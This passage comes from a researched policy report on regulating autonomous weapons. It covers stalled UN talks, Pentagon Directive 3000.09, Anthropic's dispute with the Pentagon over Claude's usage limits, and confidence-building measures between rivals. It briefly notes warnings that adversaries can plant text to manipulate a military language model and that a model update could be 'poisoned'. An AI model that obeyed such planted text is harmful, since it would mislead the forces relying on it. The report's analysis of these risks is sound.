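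Russia, China and India also stayed out, and Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty, which Le Poidevin attributes to Russian threats. Daily mine casualties had risen again to about 17 by 2024, mostly because of wars in countries such as Myanmar and Syria. The treaty saved many lives, but countries were most likely to keep to it when they did not expect an invasion.

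A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would work like the laser ban if armies found they could do without these weapons. They may not, since a Ukrainian manufacturer is already testing software that picks out soldiers. In that case the landmine treaty is the closer comparison, but this ban would be easier to abandon. A government that leaves the landmine treaty has to make or buy new mines, which takes months and is hard to hide, while one that abandoned this ban might only need to update its drones' software.

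## Why have the UN talks not produced a treaty?

The CCW decides by consensus, and Russia and the United States have used that rule to block treaty negotiations. Most states want binding rules and could negotiate them in a forum where a majority can decide. They have stayed in the CCW because its members include the countries that build many of these weapons, and a treaty without those countries would do less. After 13 years of diplomacy, they have a definition, some principles and a set of agreed elements, none of which is binding.

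### One objection is enough

Under consensus, the chair asks whether any party objects to a proposal, and it passes without a vote if none does. One objection can stop a treaty, a report or even the agenda for a meeting.

The consensus rule affects the bargaining long before anyone objects. A government that is happy without a treaty loses little if the talks fail, so a government that wants one has more reason to make concessions, especially on the final night of talks.

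Russia and the United States have reason to block a CCW protocol even though it would bind only the states that accept it. A treaty can put pressure on countries that refuse to join, as the landmine ban did on the United States, and can make allies reluctant to fight alongside an army that uses the banned weapon.

Supporters of strict treaties have also used the consensus rule to block weaker ones. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. About 50 states opposed it, mainly because they feared it would undermine an existing, stricter treaty, and the protocol failed.

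### From 2013 to the 2026 deadline

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend the development of "lethal autonomous robots" until they had agreed on rules. That November, the CCW parties decided to hold an informal meeting in 2014. They held two more before creating the expert group at the end of 2016. The UN cancelled the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because some governments had not paid their contributions. The group first met that November.

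At their 2018 annual meeting, the parties agreed to spend even less time on autonomous weapons in 2019, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018). In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. The principles are not binding, and few armies would have had to change anything to follow them.

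Supporters of a treaty hoped to start negotiations at the 2021 review conference. Instead, they got one more year of talks, with ten days of meetings, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. In March 2022, less than two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the expert group's agenda, and the delegates had to meet informally.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. A month later the CCW parties gave the expert group until 2026 to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding document, so opponents of a treaty could accept the word. The mandate also meant that the group would spend all the time before the deadline on preparatory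 work. Stop Killer Robots argues in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the long mandate was meant to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly.

### What the General Assembly votes show

The General Assembly has 193 members, and none of them has a veto. It can't make binding law itself, but a large enough majority can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty.

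The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In its disarmament committee, 164 states voted for the first resolution and 161 for the second. In November 2025, 156 voted in favour, five voted against and eight abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The number in favour rose to 163 in autumn 2026, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

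Changes of side are more informative than small changes in these totals, which mean little because some delegations miss the vote. The United States voted in favour in 2024 but against in 2025. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states as abstaining.

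Voting for these resolutions also does not commit a state to writing a treaty. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", which a cautious government could support. As the request becomes more specific, fewer states agree to it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August 2026 just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate one, and 66 of these were CCW parties, just over half the membership. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. Only about a dozen backed a one-year deadline, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold,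 2026).

### The September agreement

The expert group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a week of deletions. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental last-minute changes to a text that had taken three years to write, a United Nations transcript shows. Besides the references to predictability, traceability and ethics, the group dropped a requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets, as well as new legal reviews for weapons that an army had modified. Both provisions would have mattered for drones whose behaviour can change with a software update.

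Some of the objections were reasonable. According to another United Nations transcript, Singapore opposed wording that would require people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because air defence leaves no time for that. Israel objected to "human judgment and control" as a single phrase because readers might take it to require continuous supervision. The group could have addressed Singapore's objection with an exception for missile defence. But deleting a disputed sentence is easier than fixing it when 128 governments have to agree and only days are left.

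The group's chair called the outcome a "monumental result", but the Red Cross called it a "missed opportunity" because the group had mostly repeated general law instead of giving designers and commanders specific instructions. The Red Cross still thought the elements were a sufficient basis for a treaty. Its delegate told the meeting that the group's mandate was over and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument itself.

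### What governments wanted in November

Russia considers existing law sufficient. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and said that taking the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive.

The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, described by Edwards, it argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules more quickly and update them as technology changed. It said a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that joined, that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that well-designed ones could reduce the risk to civilians. The point about updating rules is a good one, since changing a treaty can take years, but a five-year timetable for writing the first version weakens the claim that non-binding rules could be adopted more quickly.

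Israel also called the CCW the most appropriate forum and stressed that the September elements did not settle what form a future agreement should take. India asked for enough time to continue structured discussions. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said states "inhabit different security realities". It also wanted governments to compare how they were applying the 2019 principles at home.

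China's position has been harder to determine. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. For example, a weapon that someone could switch off would not count. In September 2026 China supported developing new rules within the CCW, under a mandate that every party could accept.

European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in pushing for a binding protocol within a year. An Irish-led plan provided for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, almost as many as the expert group had met in the previous three years. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle what the group had already failed to settle. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (*Nations at UN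 talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

France and Germany had signed the October call for a strict mandate but were more flexible at the conference. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument". Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were resisting binding rules, along with the United States and Israel. Opposition therefore extended beyond the two countries that campaigners usually blame, although Russia did most of the public blocking.

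### Five days in Geneva

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could speak, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda and to letting observers such as the European Union take part, so delegates met informally. Earlier disputes of this kind had made it hard to find anyone willing to preside over the conference, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* reports.

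The most detailed account of the closed meetings comes from Løvold's newsletter, published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Almost every later draft weakened the wording.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
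| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would probably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
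| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres had asked the conference that week for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". That wording stayed in the text until the final draft.

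Negotiators agreed to give the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties will decide only after that whether the instrument should be binding, JURIST reports.

### Progress or delay?

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted it, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the outcome could be seen positively or negatively.

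The hopeful reading has more support than the campaigners acknowledge. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. CCW parties have also used the vague word "instrument" before, when they agreed in 2002 to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind by wars, and within a year they adopted a binding protocol.

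Both cases differ from the autonomous weapons talks. The cybercrime committee had a mandate to write a convention and could vote if consensus failed. The 2003 protocol mostly covered clearing up after a war, so armies gave up little. The protocol is also an exception, as the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

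Unless Russia and the United States change their positions, the expert group can produce at most a non-binding document by 2028, and either country can block even that. The November decision therefore achieved little beyond keeping every country in the talks. The September elements are more useful because armies can already use the shared definition when they review new weapons. A conference outside the CCW could also use the text as a first draft and restore what the group deleted.

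### Routes outside the CCW

Two other weapons treaties began after talks in the CCW disappointed a large group of states. In May 1996 CCW parties agreed only to tighten restrictions on landmines. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did. In November 2006 CCW parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. Norway started separate talks three months later, and 107 states adopted a treaty in May 2008. Both processes took less than 16 months. In 2021 Amnesty International called for the same approach to autonomous weapons.

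These talks were fast partly because the participants had accepted the aim before they arrived. Governments that opposed a ban could stay away or observe, but they could not block it. Canada and Norway also provided leadership and money, but no country has yet publicly offered to host a similar process for autonomous weapons.

The General Assembly could bring in more countries, including over 60 UN members that are outside the CCW. It can also adopt by vote a treaty that was blocked under a consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to three. Autonomous weapons have no finished treaty text, so the Assembly would first have to convene a negotiation. Opponents could take part and try to weaken the result,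 but they would have to win votes to do so.

Some supporters of a treaty don't want to leave the CCW. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate in November, but warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions between states. France, Germany and Italy also prefer the CCW. A group of willing states could reduce this problem by starting a separate negotiation in 2027 while still attending the expert group. They could then join a strong CCW protocol if one emerged, and would have lost less time if it didn't. But small foreign ministries would have to staff both processes, and Russia might use the new negotiation as a reason to abandon the CCW talks.

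### A treaty without the main military powers

The main objection, which Singapore raised in September, is that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" without the countries that can build and use these weapons. The cluster munitions treaty is a good test of this objection because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join it.

More than 110 countries have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. They have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which held about 179 million small bombs, and there are no confirmed reports of a member using cluster munitions since the treaty was adopted. The treaty probably had some effect outside its membership too. In 2016 the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions announced that it would stop making them, citing the political climate. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has also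 used them, and in 2023 the United States began sending it more. In 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have fewer weapons to destroy, because the same drone can run different software. They could still stop their own armies from using the banned weapons and forbid their companies to develop, sell or finance them. If Germany, France and Italy joined, this would affect a large part of Europe's arms industry. Some banned exports would still get through, as already happens with commercial computers, but a company that wanted to sell complete weapons openly would lose customers.

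A treaty that the United States and China had not joined would do almost nothing to prevent a flash war between their forces, since neither would have to follow it. Joining would also be a hard choice for countries that expect to fight a Russian army with no such limits. US allies that joined would need to know what they could do in a joint operation with American forces. The cluster munitions treaty deals with this by letting members fight alongside countries that have not joined, which made it easier for NATO members to sign but weakened the ban.

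The alternative is a weaker agreement that the United States and Russia might accept. It would cover far more of the world's autonomous weapons but might not change how anyone uses them. Countries can change their minds about a stronger treaty, as they did with the arms trade treaty. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted that treaty in 2013, but joined it in 2020. The United States voted for it and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

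## What limits exist or are proposed without a treaty?

Armies' rules, suppliers' contracts and agreements between rivals limit autonomous weapons without a treaty. An army can enforce its rules immediately, but it can also waive them. A supplier can refuse to sell a model, but usually can't see how an army uses one it has delivered. Rivals can agree how to behave and how to contact each other, but their talks take minutes at best, so only the weapons' own software can interrupt a clash that lasts seconds.

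### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It bans no type of weapon, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require human approval of each attack, because an officer can exercise that judgment before launch by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

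The testing rules require developers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. If its behaviour changes, for instance because its software has learned from new data, developers must test it again.

Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the head of research in the first review and the head of acquisition in the second.

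| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that can attack only a vehicle its pilot has chosen | No |
| Gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles while a sailor supervises | No |
| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself but damages nothing | No |
| Drone swarm that searches an area for rocket launchers | Yes |
| Weapon that selects people as targets | Yes |
| Malware or landmine | The directive doesn't apply |

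A drone with an autonomous mode needs the review even if its operators never plan to use that mode. The rule is sensible because one software setting can turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous weapon. But the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", and in a war almost any new weapon could qualify.

The Pentagon enforces the directive on itself, and can do so quickly by stopping any weapon that fails a review. It can also rewrite the directive just as quickly. Congress has required the defence secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days, to notify it of waivers and, until the end of 2029, to send it a yearly account of the autonomous weapons approved and deployed. Congress could respond by cutting a programme's funding, but that usually takes months.

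The 2023 text was still current policy in mid-2026, although its definitions were in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them. The Pentagon's plans for buying weapons are changing faster. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up an acquisition system that has fallen behind the technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

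Buying weapons faster leaves the directive in force but gives testers more to do in less time. In May 2025 Hegseth had cut about half the staff of the office that independently oversees weapons testing. The rules could therefore lose much of their effect even if no one changes them.

### China, Britain and NATO

China has published no comparable rulebook. In a 2021 position paper it urged governments to be cautious with military AI and to keep weapons under human control, but it did not explain how its own army would do so. The army may have detailed internal rules, but foreign governments can't read them, so the rules offer little reassurance.

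Britain's 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this leaves the ministry to decide how much involvement is enough. The policy is still more useful than Britain's 2017 definition, which excluded almost every real weapon.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, one of which requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Each member applies the principles to its own forces, and NATO can't punish a member that ignores them. NATO has more influence over the systems it buys itself, such as the version of Maven it ordered from Palantir in 2025, because it can write its requirements into the contract.

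### Legal reviews

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check, before they adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers have found regular review procedures in at most a few dozen. The United States has not joined, but has reviewed its new weapons since the 1970s.

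A legal review can stop a weapon before anyone uses it, which no court can do. But the lawyers who conduct it work for the government that wants the weapon, and governments rarely publish the results. Reviews also work better for a rifle than for a drone whose software changes every few weeks. If lawyers approve a drone in March and the manufacturer retrains its recognition software in June, their conclusions about how well it tells a truck from a bus may no longer hold. The UN expert group dropped a requirement to repeat the review when a weapon is modified, so each state decides how large a change must be to require a new review.

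### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. They promise to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, and build systems that people can switch off if they act in unintended ways. China, Russia and India have not joined. The declaration is not binding and has no inspectors, so a country that breaks it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment if others find out.

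A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in the same month. The United States and China both supported the first summit's general call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, backed a more detailed "blueprint". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

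The document mostly asked for things a careful army would already do, such as testing systems, training their users and keeping a clear chain of command. The United States and China, whose forces are the most likely to meet in the Taiwan Strait, declined to sign it. Such documents can still help the countries that do sign. For example, a ministry's lawyers can cite them when asking for more tests.

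### Anthropic's two restrictions

In 2026 a company tried to set its own limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute, and most of the facts in it are undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

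In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

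On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", treating Claude as a danger to the military and shutting the company out of military work. Or he might treat Claude as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The bombing of Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

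### What the other laboratories accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its contract allowed all lawful uses, but the company said the contract also barred the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy required human control. This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

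Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If only one supplier insists on a limit, the buyer can use another, so the limit mostly affects which company gets the contract.

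### Two courts and two labels

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing that the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the labels in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Suspends the measures before it | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the label before it |
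| 27 August | Rules the measures illegal | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the label, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a model it had already delivered, because it could not access, change or shut down the copies on military systems. The Pentagon had then argued instead that a future update might be "poisoned". Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei wrote that the two sides were "very close".

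The majority in Washington saw the risk differently. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed a use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions, and held that weighing such risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary.

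Both courts described real features of the model. Anthropic can't remotely turn Claude off on a military computer, but it decides what each new version will refuse to do. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Any supplier's model would be unpredictable, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

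The California ruling blocks the wider ban on Anthropic's products, but the Washington label still keeps Claude out of the military's systems and its contractors' work on them. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, including in Maven. The request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic took six months to win a final ruling in one court, and that ruling did not bring back its military business. Lin had written that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

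### Should a supplier set such limits?

One objection to limits set by companies is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Another is reliability in a crisis. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. No commander could do that with a missile 17 seconds away. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but having to call even occasionally could be a problem in a war. Thayer (2026) raises these objections in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical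 system while keeping control over its lawful uses.

Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. CNAS warns that a language model used in war may make things up or select information that confirms what analysts already believe, and that an enemy can plant text that manipulates it. Scharre adds that slow bureaucracies and purchasing rules hold back military AI more than ethical policies do, so dropping the limits would not have sped it up much.

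The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on it in 2026, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to decide.

The two restrictions also need different justifications. Whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets is a technical question. Tests like those in Directive 3000.09 could help settle it, and the answer may change with the next model. How far a government may watch its own citizens is a political question, and although a company can refuse to help, only legislators can set a limit that also binds its competitors.

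A contract like Anthropic's has large gaps as a safeguard against autonomous weapons. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia did not need a leading language model. Terms on autonomous warfare also do not cover decision-support systems. In June, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab, and that such a use would not have broken its terms. A supplier can usefully warn customers about what its model does badly, but it can't supervise wartime uses that it can't observe.

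### Slowing a clash between rivals

Confidence-building measures are meant to let rival countries know what to expect when their drones meet, which national policies and contracts do not do. Most of these measures need no new treaty, and some work much faster than others.

| Measure | Who carries it out | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a test or exercise | Governments | Days before |
| Rules on distance and signals | Crews and programmers | Minutes before a possible clash |
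| Limits on time, area and shots | The weapon's software | During the clash |
| Human approval for retaliation | Commanders | Before a reply |
| Hotline | Leaders and senior officers | Minutes to hours after |
| Review of past incidents | Senior officers | Months after |

The best model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. For years, their warships had followed each other closely and their aircraft had flown low over each other's ships. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. Any of these encounters could have led a frightened captain to open fire.

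The agreement required captains to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and to keep a safe distance from ships they were watching. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and they had to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. Each side also gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail.

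If a captain broke a rule, the other navy complained through its attaché in Moscow or Washington, and officers from both navies reviewed the year's incidents at an annual meeting. The agreement had no inspectors or courts. Each side kept to the rules because its own ships would suffer if the other stopped. The two fleets largely followed the rules even in October 1973, when they faced each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. The agreement worked less well when the governments disagreed about the law. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union considered its own.

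Horowitz proposes a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It would create a forum where governments share information about military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on the talks that China and the United States already hold on maritime incidents. The old rules need some changes for uncrewed craft, since nobody aboard can read a flag signal or fear a collision. These craft could broadcast an identifying code, keep a fixed distance from foreign vessels, and never point a targeting radar at them.

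The distance depends on how much time people need. Two uncrewed boats heading towards each other at 20 knots each close the gap by about 20 metres per second, so a two-minute warning requires about 2.5 kilometres. Two drones flying at 110 kilometres per hour each would need more than seven kilometres. Such distances seem practical in open sea, but much harder to keep in a crowded strait or over a land border.

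### Notices and zones

Advance notice of a test stops the other side from mistaking it for an attack. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' warning before they launch certain long-range missiles. A government could similarly announce the dates, area and approximate number of drones for a swarm exercise without revealing anything about the drones' software.

Advance warning of a launch can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia and other countries before launching a research rocket to study the northern lights. The message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

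Rivals could also keep autonomous weapons out of places where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as a disputed border. The nearest precedent is the 2018 military agreement between North and South Korea, which kept drones at least 10 kilometres from the border in the west and 15 in the east. Both governments abandoned it after about five years.

A zone that bans only autonomous weapons would be as hard to check as a treaty that banned them. The Korean rule was easier to check because it covered all drones, whatever software they ran. But a ban on all drones also deprives both sides of unarmed drones that could help them confirm that the other is not preparing an attack.

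### What a hotline can still stop

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between their leaders took many hours to arrive. The hotline has always carried text rather than speech, which gives each side time to translate and think.

Suppose two groups of uncrewed boats start shooting at 10 a.m. and destroy each other in three minutes. Officers need ten minutes to work out roughly what happened, and leaders are ready to talk at 10.45. That is too late to save the boats, but the leaders can still call back the crewed ships that either side has sent, because a destroyer 100 kilometres away needs almost two hours to arrive at 30 knots. A government can also make its message more believable by doing something the other side can see, such as ordering its remaining boats back to port.

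The hotline has worked this way before. On 8 June 1967, during an earlier Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* and killed 34 of its crew. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. This gave Soviet commanders a reason not to treat the aircraft as the start of an American attack.

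A hotline helps only if officials use it. India and Pakistan had a military hotline when India accidentally launched a missile in 2022, but India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An agreement could require each side to answer within, say, 30 minutes of any exchange of fire between uncrewed craft.

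### Limits inside the weapon

During the three minutes of shooting, the only limits that work are those already in the software. Designers have built limits into weapons for more than a century. The Hague rules of 1907 prohibited torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target. A 1996 CCW protocol requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in ten to fail.

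An autonomous weapon can have similar limits on time and area. Battery life already limits small drones to less than an hour, but an uncrewed boat that can stay at sea for months needs a deliberate time limit. A limit on area depends on the weapon's ability to track its position. If jamming blocks GPS and a drone's own estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, the estimate could be off by a kilometre after 50 kilometres. Programmers would have to set the limit at least that far from a border, or make the weapon stop attacking once its position becomes too uncertain.

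A remote off switch is harder to get right, because an enemy can jam the signal. The enemy can then easily disable a weapon that shuts down whenever it loses contact, but operators can't call back one that carries on. Ukraine and Russia both put software on drones to survive jamming, so neither is likely to choose drones that shut down this way. A timer avoids part of this problem because it needs no signal. A drone with a ten-minute limit could keep attacking through a short loss of contact, but not for the rest of the day.

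Requiring a person to approve retaliation may be the most useful of these limits. A ship could still shoot down incoming missiles automatically, as the Phalanx does, but an officer would have to approve any strike on the ship or base that launched them. This weakens defence only slightly, although a mobile launcher might escape during the delay. Either side can break the feedback loop by adopting the rule, even if the other does not.

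The rule would have to require human approval for each response. Otherwise, a commander under pressure might approve all return fire for the next six hours. A human decision would then be on record, but the machines would still return fire as they did before.
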